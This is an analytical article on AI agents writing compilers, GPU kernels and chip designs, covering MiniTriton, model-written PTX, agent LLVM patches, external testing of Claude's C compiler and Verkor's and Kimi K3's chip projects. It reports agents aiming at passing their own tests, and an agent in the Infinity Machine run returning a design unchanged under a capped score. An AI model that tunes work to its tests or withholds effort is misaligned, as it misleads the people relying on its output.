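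Moonshot reports that MiniTriton is at least as fast as Triton and PyTorch's compiler on the benchmarks it supports, and faster than Triton on some workloads. Moonshot doesn't say how many benchmarks these are or how many others MiniTriton can't run. The two baselines overlap, because PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code for many operations. For memory-bound kernels, matching Triton is a modest achievement, since any reasonable compiler can get close to the bandwidth limit. Matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores, the GPU's specialised matrix units, is a much harder test. Moonshot says that MiniTriton "already rivals" Triton there, but gives no figure in the text.

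Moonshot also used MiniTriton's kernels to train nanoGPT, a small language model that researchers often use for experiments. Training was stable, and the loss (the model's prediction error) stayed close to that of a reference run, with minor divergence. This is a useful test because the kernels have to work together over many steps, and a serious error in one of them would usually spoil the training. A small error might not, because training tolerates some noise. The loss curve alone isn't enough to tell whether the divergence came from a slight fault or from harmless differences in rounding.

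Moonshot describes this as building a GPU programming system "from scratch", but the phrase means less here than in Carlini's project:

| Stage | Claude's C compiler at its announcement | MiniTriton |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | Own | Own |
| IR | Own | Own tile-level layer over MLIR |
| Optimisation | Own | Own passes |
| Code generation | Own, except 16-bit x86 code from GCC | PTX pipeline |
| Assembler and linker | GCC's in the demonstration | NVIDIA's software for translating PTX |

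MLIR provides data structures for storing a program, rules for defining new operations and a system for running passes in sequence. It also includes ways to compile a high-level IR to PTX through LLVM's back end. If MiniTriton uses one of these, LLVM chooses many of the instructions, and K3 wrote less of the code generator than the description suggests.

Professional engineers would also use MLIR, and Triton itself runs MLIR passes, so MLIR doesn't give MiniTriton an unfair advantage over Triton. K3 still had to design the tile operations and work out how to map them onto the GPU, which is much of the difficulty. K3 built MiniTriton "from scratch" in the sense that it started without an existing version, but it didn't write everything between the kernel language and the chip.

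### Using a model in place of the compiler

Claude's C compiler and MiniTriton are ordinary programs that anyone can run without a language model, and they translate a file in a fraction of a second. Some engineers now ask whether agents could skip the compiler and write the low-level code themselves. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) quotes the developers of TVM, a compiler for AI models, who still want a compiler between the agent and the hardware. They argue that a small, stable foundation gives agents shared tools, so agents don't have to reinvent them for every kernel.

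Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, tried leaving the compiler out. They gave GPT-6 Astra kernels in Triton and had it write the PTX directly. The input sizes, the number of threads and the target GPU were fixed in advance. The aim was to find the fastest PTX program $P$ that gives the same result as the Triton kernel $K$, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, on every permitted input:

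$$P(x) \approx_{\epsilon} K(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The harness tests, times and profiles each attempt, comparing it with Triton on random inputs. After each round, the model makes a plan and several subagents carry it out independently. Only a version that is correct and faster can become the starting point for the next round.

The researchers first checked that the model was really reading the code. It correctly translated randomly generated kernels of about 150 lines that implemented no known algorithm. When given a kernel named after the ReLU function with comments asking for GELU, it followed the code and ignored the misleading comments.

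On 12 common kernels and three generations of NVIDIA GPU, the PTX ran at 0.83 to 2.23 times the speed of Triton's. Simple operations such as ReLU ran within about 1% of Triton's speed. Convolution gained the most, because the model found a way to reuse numbers that neighbouring windows of an image share. The slowest was 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, at 0.83 times Triton's speed, while 8-bit matrix multiplication on the same chip reached 1.61 times.

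The system also translated ten kernels from recent research for the B200. Among these, the best result was on a kernel for BitDelta, a method that stores changes to a model's weights in one bit each. It ran at 3.34 times Triton's speed. The AI model's technique was to unpack those bits directly into the format the Tensor Cores need, and Triton's compiler had no equivalent.

Costa and colleagues repeated four of the B200 experiments five times. The speedup over Triton ranged from 1.71 to 2.23 for convolution, with an average of 2.00, and from 1.08 to 1.37 for FlashAttention, with an average of 1.24. The figures in the paper's summary, 2.23 and 1.37, are the best of five attempts, so a user who pays for one attempt should expect less. Triton is the right baseline for deciding whether a model can replace Triton's compiler, but the results don't show that the model beats expert-written kernels,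 which can be faster than Triton's.

The ability to match Triton's speed appears to be new. With the same budget, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed on 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.5 reached 0.87 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to match Triton.

Checking is a bigger problem for this approach than for a compiler, because engineers can test a compiler once and use it on many programs, but they have to check each piece of PTX a model writes. Testing on random inputs can't show that two kernels agree on every permitted input, so Costa and colleagues also used Volta, which follows every thread symbolically and tries to prove that the kernels compute the same thing. The original Volta didn't support many of the instructions that make recent GPUs fast. When the model had to write kernels that Volta could verify, matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from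 1.03 to 0.24 times Triton's speed, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78.

The researchers then extended Volta and could verify 10 of the 12 common kernels and 6 of the 10 recent ones. The BitDelta kernels aren't among them, so the code behind the study's largest speed-up was checked only with random tests. The extension also increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 to 60,000 lines, and an error in how it models an instruction could lead to a false proof. Even a valid proof treats numbers as exact, so it doesn't cover rounding errors.

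Translation by a model is also expensive. Simple kernels generally cost less than $1.50 each, and convolution and matrix multiplication cost roughly $5 to $12, while Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds. Using a model can be worth the money for a kernel that runs billions of times, but not for a programmer who recompiles after every small change. Costa and colleagues think the approach is most promising for new chips that don't have a good compiler yet.

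### Adding an optimisation to LLVM

Most compiler engineers spend their time improving an existing compiler, which requires somewhat different skills from writing a new one. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work using 19 changes that human contributors had made to LLVM, the collection of compiler components behind Clang. For each change, they gave agents the original request and the code from before the change.

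All the tasks involved peephole optimisations, which replace a few instructions with a more efficient equivalent. One request was to optimise code that shifts 4 to the right by $x$ places and keeps only the last bit. In binary, 4 is 100, so the last bit is 1 only when $x = 2$, and the compiler can replace both steps with the comparison $x = 2$. The human contributor generalised this to every power of two and added a rule for numbers like 15 (binary 1111), where the last bit is 1 whenever $x < 4$. A patch by OpenAI's Codex agent covered the powers of two but missed numbers like 15 and one of the two kinds of right shift.

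Xu and colleagues created up to 1,000 variations of the test cases for each task. They used Alive2, a tool that proves whether a rewrite preserves a program's meaning, and estimated the speed of the resulting code with another tool. A patch counted as valid only if no variation became incorrect or slower than the unoptimised code. To match the human patch, it also had to produce code at least as fast as the human's on every variation. Each model had three attempts per task:

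| Model | Tasks with a valid patch | Tasks with a patch that matched the human's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 79% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 37% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 68% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 42% |

Nearly all the patches compiled. On individual test cases, the agents' patches were valid 97.0% to 98.5% of the time, about the same as the human patches at 98.4%. The percentages in the table are lower because one bad case in a thousand is enough to fail a task. By that standard, the human patches would have failed 9 of the 19 tasks. In almost all the human failures, the code became slower, and none changed what a program computes. Each of the two GPT models had patches that changed what a program computes on at least five tasks, which is far more serious than slower code in a compiler that millions of people use.

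The most common fault was a rule that was too narrow, as in the Codex example. The next most common was missing a condition that LLVM developers know well but that rarely appears in the requests. Replacing a shift with a comparison saves work only if nothing else needs the shifted number. Otherwise the compiler has to keep the shift and add the comparison, which makes the program slower. Some patches also added a rule that undid an existing one, so the compiler switched between the two forms forever.

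All four models are older or smaller than the best ones now available, so current agents would probably do better. The results still help explain why Claude's C compiler can build Linux but produces such slow code. A good optimiser needs many rules like these, each with exact conditions, and ordinary tests don't detect rules that are missing or too narrow.

Agents sometimes improved on the human patches. In one task, the compiler had to add up eight copies of a one-bit number. The total is always even, so its last bit is always 0, and the agents' patches reduced the whole calculation to that constant. The human patch left a longer calculation that counts bits. The agents' version failed LLVM's tests because the tests required the exact output of the human patch. Xu and colleagues submitted a correction, which LLVM accepted.

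## Testing a compiler written by agents

Claude's C compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, but the agents that wrote it had spent two weeks trying to pass those tests. When Carlini noticed Claude making a new kind of mistake, he designed new tests to catch it. So the pass rate is a poor guide to how often the compiler mistranslates code unlike the tests.

A mistranslation can easily go unnoticed, because the programmer gets no error message and the program is only sometimes wrong. For example, the version of GCC in Ubuntu 8.04 miscompiled a small function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the function returned "yes". Faults that are rare in any one file also become likely in a large program. The default x86 build of Linux 6.9 has 2,844 C files, so a compiler with a one in a thousand chance of mistranslating each file would compile the whole kernel correctly only about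 6% of the time ($0.999^{2844}$).

Not every mistranslation does harm, and researchers disagree about how many do (*A clever way to find compiler bugs*, 2019). *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) took known bugs and checked whether compiling real applications triggered them, how much they changed the machine code, and whether the applications' own tests then failed.

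### Tests the agents haven't seen

The simplest remedy is a held-out suite, which the agents never run. Even good suites miss many faulty programs, though. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents got a problem statement and one correct solution, and searched for inputs that break programs the official tests had accepted. Codex found that 589 of 20,375 programs (2.9%) were faulty. Five agents together found at least 906, so each agent missed some. *Kaizen* (2026) reports a larger gap between passing a check and being correct, for programs that AI models translated from CUDA to another parallel programming system. For two of the programs, up to 94% and 100% of the translations compiled, but none was correct.

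Claude's compiler did well when outsiders tested it on small programs. *Evaluating Claude’s C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) covered about ten areas of the language, including function pointers, special floating-point values and functions with a variable number of arguments, and the valid programs gave the same results as with GCC. A compiler engineer tried obscure examples from a book on the C standard and found that the compiler supported many rarely used features (*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Shape of Code, 2026). These tests are too few to estimate an error rate, but a compiler that worked only on its own test suite would probably have failed more of them.

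### Random programs

A program generator can supply as many unseen tests as needed. Csmith, for example, writes random C programs. The tester compiles each one with two compilers, runs both versions and compares their output, a form of differential testing. C leaves the result of some operations open, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so Csmith has to avoid them or two correct compilers could disagree. *Finding and understanding bugs in C compilers* (2011) reports that three years of testing with Csmith found more than 325 new bugs, and that every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

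Regehr (2026), whose research group made Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, tested Claude's compiler with both. In an earlier test posted on GitHub, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr collected more failures with YARPGen and used a tool to shrink each failing program to a few lines. One of these programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1,119,164,001.

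Division is slow, so compilers often replace it with multiplication. To divide by 3, they can multiply by 1,431,655,766, divide by $2^{32}$ (a fast shift) and drop the fraction. This is exact for positive numbers up to 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. For the number in Regehr's example, it gives 1,119,164,002, which is one too high. One bug in Claude's compiler was of this general type. It used a fast division method meant for signed 32-bit numbers on unsigned numbers that were too large for it. Another bug made the compiler treat $-8$ as a negative number in places where C requires it to wrap around to 4,294,967,288.

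Regehr gave the shortened programs to OpenAI's Codex, which fixed 11 bugs with only GCC and LLVM as references for guidance. Overnight runs of about 200,000 tests with each tool then found no more mistranslations. If the tests are independent, the remaining failure rate on such programs is very probably below 1 in 65,000. But the tools cover only part of C. For example, they generate only single-threaded programs, so they wouldn't catch the compiler's failure to protect values shared between threads.

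The 11 bugs were mostly what Regehr would expect from someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and he doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. But the compiler evidently wasn't too specialised for its tests to be made general with a modest set of repairs.

*Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* found a similar pattern in Axon, the compiler that an agent wrote with proofs. In the first half hour, 82% of 8,200 random assembly programs exposed a fault. After five repairs, another 4,600 programs exposed none. A high failure rate can thus come from a few faults that many programs hit, so the number of distinct faults is a better guide to how much work remains.

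Those five faults were in Axon's assembly printer and its model of how the processor behaves, which its proofs don't cover. The study also found an optimisation that put two values in the same register, so that one overwrote the other. Axon's proved checker had already rejected the result, so the fault caused some loss of speed but couldn't produce a wrong program. CompCert, a human-written C compiler with a similar kind of proof, is further evidence for this approach. About six CPU-years of testing with Csmith found no case where CompCert's verified part produced wrong code.

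Few compilers in everyday use have such proofs. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes three days of random testing, with help from Codex and Claude, on NVIDIA's ptxas, which turns PTX into machine code. In those three days, ptxas mistranslated 40 test programs, some probably because of the same bug, and the count was about 80 a week later. A few wrong translations don't by themselves put a compiler below professional standards. The kind of bug and how easily it turns up matter more.

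### Real software on other people's machines

Large programs test combinations of features that small tests miss, and many come with their own tests. The compiler's README, Anthropic's *CCC*, lists 7,331 FFmpeg tests that pass on x86 and ARM. These tests compare hand-written assembly routines with C versions of the same functions, so if the compiler mistranslates a C version, the results should differ. But the agents had worked directly on FFmpeg and several other listed projects, so those projects aren't held-out tests.

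Some early users couldn't compile the README's own example, a program that prints one line of text, because the compiler couldn't find `stddef.h` and `stdarg.h`, two files that normally come with a C compiler. Claude's compiler used GCC's copies, and looked for them only in the folders that GCC versions 10 to 14 use. On a newer Linux system with GCC 15, the files were in a different folder. *Fix #1* (figitaki, 2026), posted on 6 February, the day after the announcement, proposed adding the folders for versions 15 and 16. Other users replied that their systems kept the files in still other folders. A copy of the discussion from March or later still shows the proposal as open.

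The fault was small, but it shows how the agents' test environment had limited the compiler. System headers are a known difficulty in writing a C compiler, and lemon (2026), who is writing one, calls them the first obstacle, since a compiler that can't read `stdio.h` can't get past a one-line program.

*CCC vs GCC* (2026) tested Claude's compiler on the Linux kernel on 8 February, using a virtual machine with six processor cores and 16 GB of memory. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files without an error, while GCC handled the assembly files and the 16-bit boot code. Linking then failed with 40,784 undefined references, so the build produced no kernel. Carlini had reported a bootable kernel, but his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker. The later test used GCC only for the assembly files and boot code, so it probably relied on Claude's assembler for the C files. Many of the errors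 involved tables that an assembler has to write correctly, so Claude's assembler may have caused them. Repeating the build with GCC's assembler would test this.

In the same test, the compiler built SQLite, which returned the right results for every query and passed five checks of difficult cases such as integer overflow. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, an April Fools' article with real measurements, tested the compiler on the C programs in the SPEC CPU2017 benchmark. One of these, a version of GCC, crashed every time on an ARM processor and completed only some of its runs on x86.

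### Speed of the output

Published comparisons of speed differ enormously:

| Test program | Compared with unoptimised GCC | Compared with optimised GCC |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, 42 operations | 737 times as long | 1,242 times as long |
| Loop with 32 variables | 4.2 times as long | 41.6 times as long |
| Turing machine simulator | 12% faster | 2.76 times as long |

The first two rows come from *CCC vs GCC*, and the last comes from Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*. Chips and Cheese ran eight SPEC programs on three processors and found an average performance loss of more than 70% compared with GCC, so the programs took roughly three times as long or more.

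Much of the slowdown comes from poor use of registers. Before adding two numbers that are already in registers, Claude's compiler copies both to memory and reads them back. This extra work slows simpler processors more than modern desktop ones, which can hide some of the delay.

One query accounts for nearly all of the SQLite figure. It selects the rows of one table whose value doesn't appear in another, and took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without it, the whole benchmark would have taken around 10 to 20 times as long as with unoptimised GCC, not 737 times. A fourfold slowdown in every step would make the whole query only four times slower, so it can't explain this result, although *CCC vs GCC* attributes the result to such a slowdown compounding over a billion steps.

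The version of SQLite compiled with GCC can't have gone through a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. That time allows about half a microsecond for each of the 100,000 rows, which is enough to look up a value in an index but not to search 10,000 rows for it. The two versions of SQLite were probably using different methods. Claude's compiler may have mistranslated the code that chooses or carries out the faster method, which would slow the query but leave its answers correct. A good first check would be to compare the query plans that SQLite can print for the two versions.

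Tests that check only a program's output also miss optimisations that do nothing. Shape of Code found code in the compiler for reusing the results of repeated calculations, but no sign of this reuse in the machine code it produced.

### Invalid programs and maintainable code

A compiler should also reject programs that break the rules of C. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested both compilers on six invalid programs. GCC gave an error or a warning for each. Claude's compiler caught a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable, but silently accepted text stored in an integer variable, a call with too many arguments, a function without a return type and a variable defined twice.

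Shape of Code found similar gaps and suggests that the model learned mostly from code that compiles, so it saw few programs that a compiler must reject. The tests are another likely cause, since an agent can get Linux and PostgreSQL to build without adding error messages. Shape of Code points to a free set of tests for the 80 sections of the C standard that require a compiler to report violations. Adding these to the agents' tests would probably help, though they would then no longer be held out.

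Testing whether a person could maintain the compiler is harder. Shape of Code found the source surprisingly well organised after a few hours of reading. It has about 106,000 lines in 351 files, and a detailed README in each of 32 directories. But the parser and the machine-code generators have few comments, and the code uses long chains of function calls that do very little.

Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reviewed the design and the project's history. He compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project, with an architecture much like LLVM's, and was impressed that the agents had kept such a large system coherent. He criticised the code generator as a "toy", the parser for recovering poorly from errors, and the optimiser for rereading assembly text instead of using an intermediate representation. One of Regehr's 11 bugs was in a late optimisation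 of this kind, which merged a comparison with the jump that followed even if an instruction in between had changed the value in the register.

Lattner also thought that the compiler didn't read system headers and instead had built-in versions of the parts its tests needed. That can't be entirely right, because the error message from the failed one-line program shows it reading `/usr/include/stdio.h`. He concluded more broadly that the agents had aimed at passing tests and that the compiler wouldn't generalise well. Regehr's results, published two weeks later, suggest that the compiler was easier to generalise than Lattner expected, at least for arithmetic and other core features.

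The 11 repairs show that another agent could work with the code. But Regehr made them in his own copy and didn't try to judge their quality. A better test of maintainability would be to have engineers new to the code make a few typical changes, then measure how long the work takes and what it breaks.

### What "clean-room" means

Carlini calls the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access while writing it. The term usually means that programmers work only from a description of what the original code does and have never seen the code itself, which isn't true of a model that learned from existing compilers. Lattner considers it clear that GCC and LLVM were in the training data, and says that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a critic who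 says the agents had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce".

The critics are right by the usual definition, but knowing that Claude learned from a compiler doesn't tell us how much of it Claude copied. Lattner studied GCC before building Clang, and finds it ridiculous to criticise the project for learning from earlier work. But he takes the question of copying seriously, and notes that observers found headers and utility code that strongly resembled existing versions. Shape of Code searched for some of the compiler's comments and found no matches elsewhere. The lack of matches is weak evidence against copying, because a model can easily reword comments while translating code into another language.

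A stronger test would remove names and comments and compare the structure of the code with that of GCC, LLVM and smaller C compilers. It would need a baseline, such as the similarity between two compilers that people wrote independently, because textbook methods make all compilers somewhat alike. The header files are worth checking separately because they are in C, so copied passages could match the originals word for word.

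Code can be newly written without containing new ideas. Lattner saw "nothing novel" in the compiler, and Carlini hadn't asked for anything novel. But training data can't fully explain the result, because earlier Claude models had presumably also learned from GCC and LLVM, and they couldn't produce a compiler that built Linux.

Testing the agents on an unfamiliar language would help show how much the model depends on compilers it remembers. Researchers could design a language about as complicated as C, write a specification and tests of similar quality, and give the same agents the same budget for each language. If the agents did nearly as well on the new language, memory of C compilers can't have mattered much, though general knowledge of how compilers work would still matter. If they did far worse, the C result would depend heavily on existing code. For a fair comparison, the new language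 would need its own reference for finding faults, or the agents working on C would have to do without GCC.

None of this shows whether the compiler is useful. Regehr says people who work on production compilers wouldn't even consider it a useful prototype, and GCC is free, faster and more reliable. For a new chip or language with no good compiler, a slow but correct one could be valuable even if every idea in it came from GCC. Copied code could still be a problem, because the company would have to comply with the original's licence.

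## Designing a chip from a specification

Chip design, like compiling, is a series of translations, but the feedback is slower. An agent may wait minutes or hours to learn whether a change to a chip design helped, compared with seconds to rerun a failing test when writing a compiler.

### From a sentence to a layout

The specification for a multiply-accumulate unit, the basic building block of AI chips, might read: "On every clock cycle, multiply two four-bit numbers and add the product to a 20-bit running total. Run at 1 GHz." The next step is to choose the architecture, which is how the work is organised. The main choice here is whether the multiplication and the addition share a clock cycle or take one each.

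The engineer then writes the RTL code. In Verilog, a common language for this, the unit's main line is `total <= total + a * b;`, which takes effect at each tick of the clock. The code describes circuits that all work at the same time, although it looks like ordinary software. A simulator runs it with a testbench, which supplies inputs and checks outputs. If the inputs are 3 and 5 for three cycles, the total should be 45.

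Synthesis turns the RTL into standard cells, which are ready-made gates and registers from the library for a manufacturing process. Placement gives each cell a position, and routing draws the wires between them. Until routing is done, the software can only estimate how long the wires will be and how much they will slow the signals.

A timing tool next adds up the delays on every path from one register to another. Suppose the multiplier takes 450 picoseconds, the adder 500 and the registers 100, for a total of 1,050. A 1 GHz clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds, so

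$$\text{slack} = T_{\text{clock}} - T_{\text{path}} = 1000 - 1050 = -50 \text{ ps}$$

Timing closure requires a slack of zero or more on every path. The engineer could lower the clock to 952 MHz, or add a register between the multiplier and the adder. The register would create two paths of 550 and 600 picoseconds, short enough even for 1.6 GHz. But the total would arrive a cycle later, so the engineer would have to adjust any circuit that uses it, then repeat the simulation, synthesis and layout.

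The final product is a GDSII file, which contains the shapes on every layer of the chip. A further check compares these shapes with the factory's design rules, and another confirms that the wiring matches the intended circuit. For an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can reconfigure, the tools instead assign the design to logic blocks already on the chip.

### Feedback and waiting times

The times below are rough figures for a small design. A large chip can take days at the later steps.

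| Step | Feedback to the agent | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Its own calculations and reviews | Minutes |
| RTL | Syntax errors and warnings | Seconds |
| Simulation | Wrong outputs and a record of every signal | Seconds to hours |
| Synthesis | Number of cells, area, estimated delays | Minutes |
| Placement and routing | Crowded areas, rule violations, actual wire lengths | Minutes to hours |
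| Timing analysis | The slowest paths and their slack | Minutes |
| Layout checks | Location of each error | Minutes to hours |

*Infinity Machine* (2026), a research agent's project from October, puts the time for a full evaluation of a small AI accelerator at 10 to 12 minutes. An agent that tests one version at a time gets five or six results an hour, or fewer than 300 in 48 hours. As with kernels, the agent should run quick checks before a full evaluation.

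*ChipArc* (2026) describes a system that runs functional checks on each new version of a circuit, then ranks the versions that pass by their area after synthesis and estimated running time. In one experiment, agents based on Kimi K3 used 1,492 evaluations in 119 sessions, for $55. The circuit shrank by two thirds. The number of cycles per transaction fell from 229 to 59.6, and the shortest workable clock period fell from 20.35 to 1.47 nanoseconds. Multiplied together, these figures show that the time per transaction fell from 4,660 to 88 nanoseconds, making the final circuit about 53 times as fast.

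The agents started from a naive design that a model had generated, so the result doesn't show that they can match an expert. The final layout had 0.51 nanoseconds of slack at its 2-nanosecond clock, which the agents could have traded for a smaller circuit. They had no reason to, because the ranking was based on early estimates rather than timing after routing.

Scoring mistakes can waste an entire run. In *Infinity Machine*, the engineers first set the scale so that the original accelerator had the top score of 1. The first two attempts improved on that design, and later ones could not earn a higher score. One agent, told to rewrite the design aggressively, returned it unchanged. The engineers cancelled the session and moved the top of the scale to 100 femtojoules of energy, well below what the best design used. Later agents found further savings, in one case by combining two earlier ideas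 to cut energy from 274.9 to 252.8 femtojoules.

Some impressive progress at the later steps comes from the tools rather than the agent. *ChipOmni* (2026) reports that an agent took a small RISC-V system from a text description to a layout of 5.42 square millimetres with 224,181 cells. (RISC-V is a free, open instruction set, the list of commands that a processor understands.) During routing, the number of design-rule violations fell from 82,385 to zero in seven passes, but the open-source layout software OpenROAD repeats such passes automatically, moving wires until the conflicts disappear. The agent fixed errors such as faulty start-up code and inconsistent RTL, then produced a design that the router could finish. The final layout passed its design-rule and wiring checks.

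### Verkor's processor

Verkor gave its agent, Design Conductor, a 219-word specification for a small RISC-V processor called VerCore. Verkor specified the instruction set, the connections to the caches (small, fast memories beside the processor) and a five-stage pipeline, which lets the processor work on up to five instructions at once. The processor had to average at most 1.5 cycles per instruction and run at 1.6 GHz. Verkor also asked for the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small benchmark program. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, a compiler, the Spike simulator and OpenROAD.

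The agent first wrote a design proposal and had a subagent review it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote each module with its own testbench, assembled the processor and compared it with Spike. One comparison failed at the third register write, where Spike put hexadecimal 3224 in register 2 and the new processor put 300C in register 5.

To find the cause, the agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a spreadsheet file and searched it with Python. When the program jumped to a new address, the processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and it executed that instruction instead of discarding it. This sort of feedback is close to ideal for an engineer because it includes the first wrong value and everything that led to it.

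Once the test programs passed, the agent used timing reports to improve the design. For example, it compared versions in which a taken branch, where the program jumps elsewhere, wastes one cycle or two. Deciding the branch earlier saves a cycle but puts more logic on one path, which may lower the clock rate. Suppose one instruction in ten is a taken branch and the processor averages 1.2 cycles per instruction with one wasted cycle per taken branch. A second wasted cycle raises the average to 1.3, so deciding early makes the processor faster unless it lowers the clock rate by more than about 8%. The agent took both versions through layout and found that the one with the earlier decision still reached the required clock rate.

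After 12 hours, the best version ran at 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark. That is 2.2 points per megahertz, an ordinary result for a small processor of this type. Krishna and colleagues stopped the run once it had used a set number of tokens, so the agent might have come closer to the target with more time.

Some of the project's descriptions overstate the result. The paper's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the test programs named in the paper are CoreMark and the checksum program MD5. Linux on RISC-V normally needs atomic instructions and special control registers, and the specified instruction set includes neither. The reported area of 2,809 square micrometres excludes the caches, and the tests used a software model of them. The paper also describes the layout as ready for tape-out, but no factory could make it as it stands, because the agent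 used ASAP7, an academic process design kit for an imagined 7-nanometre process.

Automatic processor design also predates language-model agents. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) reports a method that took under five hours to infer the circuit logic of a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and correct outputs. That processor did start Linux, and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX from 1991. Design Conductor, by contrast, worked from text, chose a pipeline and revised it when the layout was too slow.

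The agent's mistakes were often those of a software programmer. In one case, it assumed that fewer dependent lines of Verilog would make a path faster, although one line can produce a few gates or thousands. In another, it started adding pipeline stages to fix a timing failure before looking for a simpler cause. It corrected both errors using the timing reports, but this used extra time and tokens. The specification also mattered a great deal. When Krishna and colleagues left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much worse.

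### Verkor's later designs

In May, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor 2.0*, described a new harness with models released in April. They selected four of its designs for the paper from a larger number of test tasks. The durations below come from their figures relative to the 12-hour run:

| Design | Starting point | Duration | Token cost relative to VerCore |
|---|---|---|---|
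| VerTQ, an AI accelerator | A page of instructions, research papers and existing software | 80 hours | 12 |
| AES encryption core | A short request, later extended | 48 hours | 4 |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | A few sentences, later changed | 9 hours | 2.1 |
| Summing feature for a network switch | Several pages of instructions and an existing design | 4 hours | 0.8 |

A circuit's size is a poor predictor of how long the job takes. The adder is tiny, but it took more than twice as long as the switch feature because the agent put most of its effort into testing. For the switch, a person had already decided where the new circuits should go, how they should share connections and what to do when several finished at once.

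VerTQ is the best evidence of design ability. It implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens. Critics had suggested that the models behind Design Conductor learned from the many RISC-V processors available online. Krishna and colleagues call that objection "specious". It is reasonable for the first project but weaker for VerTQ, since they know of no other hardware for TurboQuant. The agent had to turn a mathematical description and ordinary software into an architecture, and decide how to spread it over an FPGA made of several connected dies.

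The agent wrote its own arithmetic circuits to save space and time, then spent much of the run tracing small differences between the circuits' results and the software's. Most came from acceptable rounding, but one came from a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some exponentials, which the agent replaced with a more precise one.

VerTQ's run ended with a 125 MHz FPGA layout and simulation tests. The full-model test covered a context of only 64 tokens because Verkor had too few simulation servers for a longer one. Compression matters most for contexts of many thousands of tokens, so this test provides little evidence of how well the design would work in its intended use.

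It's also unclear which version the FPGA layout contains. The version with the headline figure of 5,129 arithmetic units has eight attention decoders and needs about 1.9 million of the FPGA's small logic tables. The FPGA has only about 1.7 million, and the layout occupies three of its four dies. The version with one decoder needs about 500,000 and would fit easily. The quoted area of 5.7 square millimetres in a TSMC process is also an estimate for the larger version, not the size of a finished layout.

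The encryption core shows more clearly that the agent can adapt a design to its target. On an FPGA, it built the central substitution step of AES from the chip's logic tables. For ASAP7, it split the same step into many short stages, giving a 60-stage pipeline that runs at 3.2 GHz. The core accepts 128 bits per cycle, so its throughput is about 410 billion bits per second. The user had explained that the first design would be slow on ASAP7 and suggested deeper pipelining, but the agent worked out the stages.

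The new version still misjudged some problems. It proposed complicated changes to the RTL when changing a setting in a layout script would have been enough, and sometimes aimed for an unnecessarily high clock rate. When asked how many floating-point units a design contained, it could spend 20 minutes checking an answer it already had.

### Kimi K3's chip

Kimi K3 worked for 48 hours with open-source tools and the Nangate library, a set of cells for an academic 45-nanometre process. Kimi describes the result as a chip for a "nano model" with K3's architecture. The chip contains 1.46 million standard cells and has an array of multiply-accumulate units for four-bit weights. The array also performs dequantization, which multiplies a stored weight by a scale to turn it back into an ordinary number, so a stored 5 with a scale of 0.02 becomes 0.1.

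Digital Citizen's *Kimi K3 AI model reportedly designed a functional inference chip* gives more exact figures of 3.981 square millimetres for the area and 8,721 tokens per second for the simulated speed. The area is plausible. At this process size, a bit of SRAM (fast on-chip memory) takes about a third of a square micrometre, so the chip's 0.277 MB needs roughly 0.7 square millimetres. The remaining area allows about 2.2 square micrometres per standard cell. In the Nangate library, a simple gate takes 0.8 square micrometres and a register 4.5, so a mixture of the two could average 2.2.

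Moonshot didn't say in its announcement what K3 used for the chip's SRAM. The Nangate library contains no memory blocks, and open-source projects often use placeholders with an assumed size and speed. If K3 did the same, the chip's area and timing depend partly on those assumptions.

A clock rate of 100 MHz is also an easy target. It gives signals 10 nanoseconds to get from one register to the next, enough to pass through well over a hundred gates, while VerCore's clock allows 0.68 nanoseconds. VerCore's timing is much tighter, even allowing for the different manufacturing processes. But K3's chip has more than six times as many cells as *ChipOmni*'s system, which makes it harder in that respect. Each attempt at a complete layout probably took hours, which would have limited how many K3 could try in two days.

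### How large is the nano model?

Moonshot's announcement gives neither the number of weights in the nano model nor where the chip stores them. The published figures still set some limits. Each token takes

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \text{ cycles per second}}{8{,}721 \text{ tokens per second}} \approx 11{,}500 \text{ cycles}$$

The 0.277 MB of SRAM can hold 554,000 four-bit numbers. If all the model's weights are stored there, it has at most 554,000 of them, and probably fewer, since the chip also has to store scales and intermediate results. K3 itself has 2.8 trillion weights, about five million times as many.

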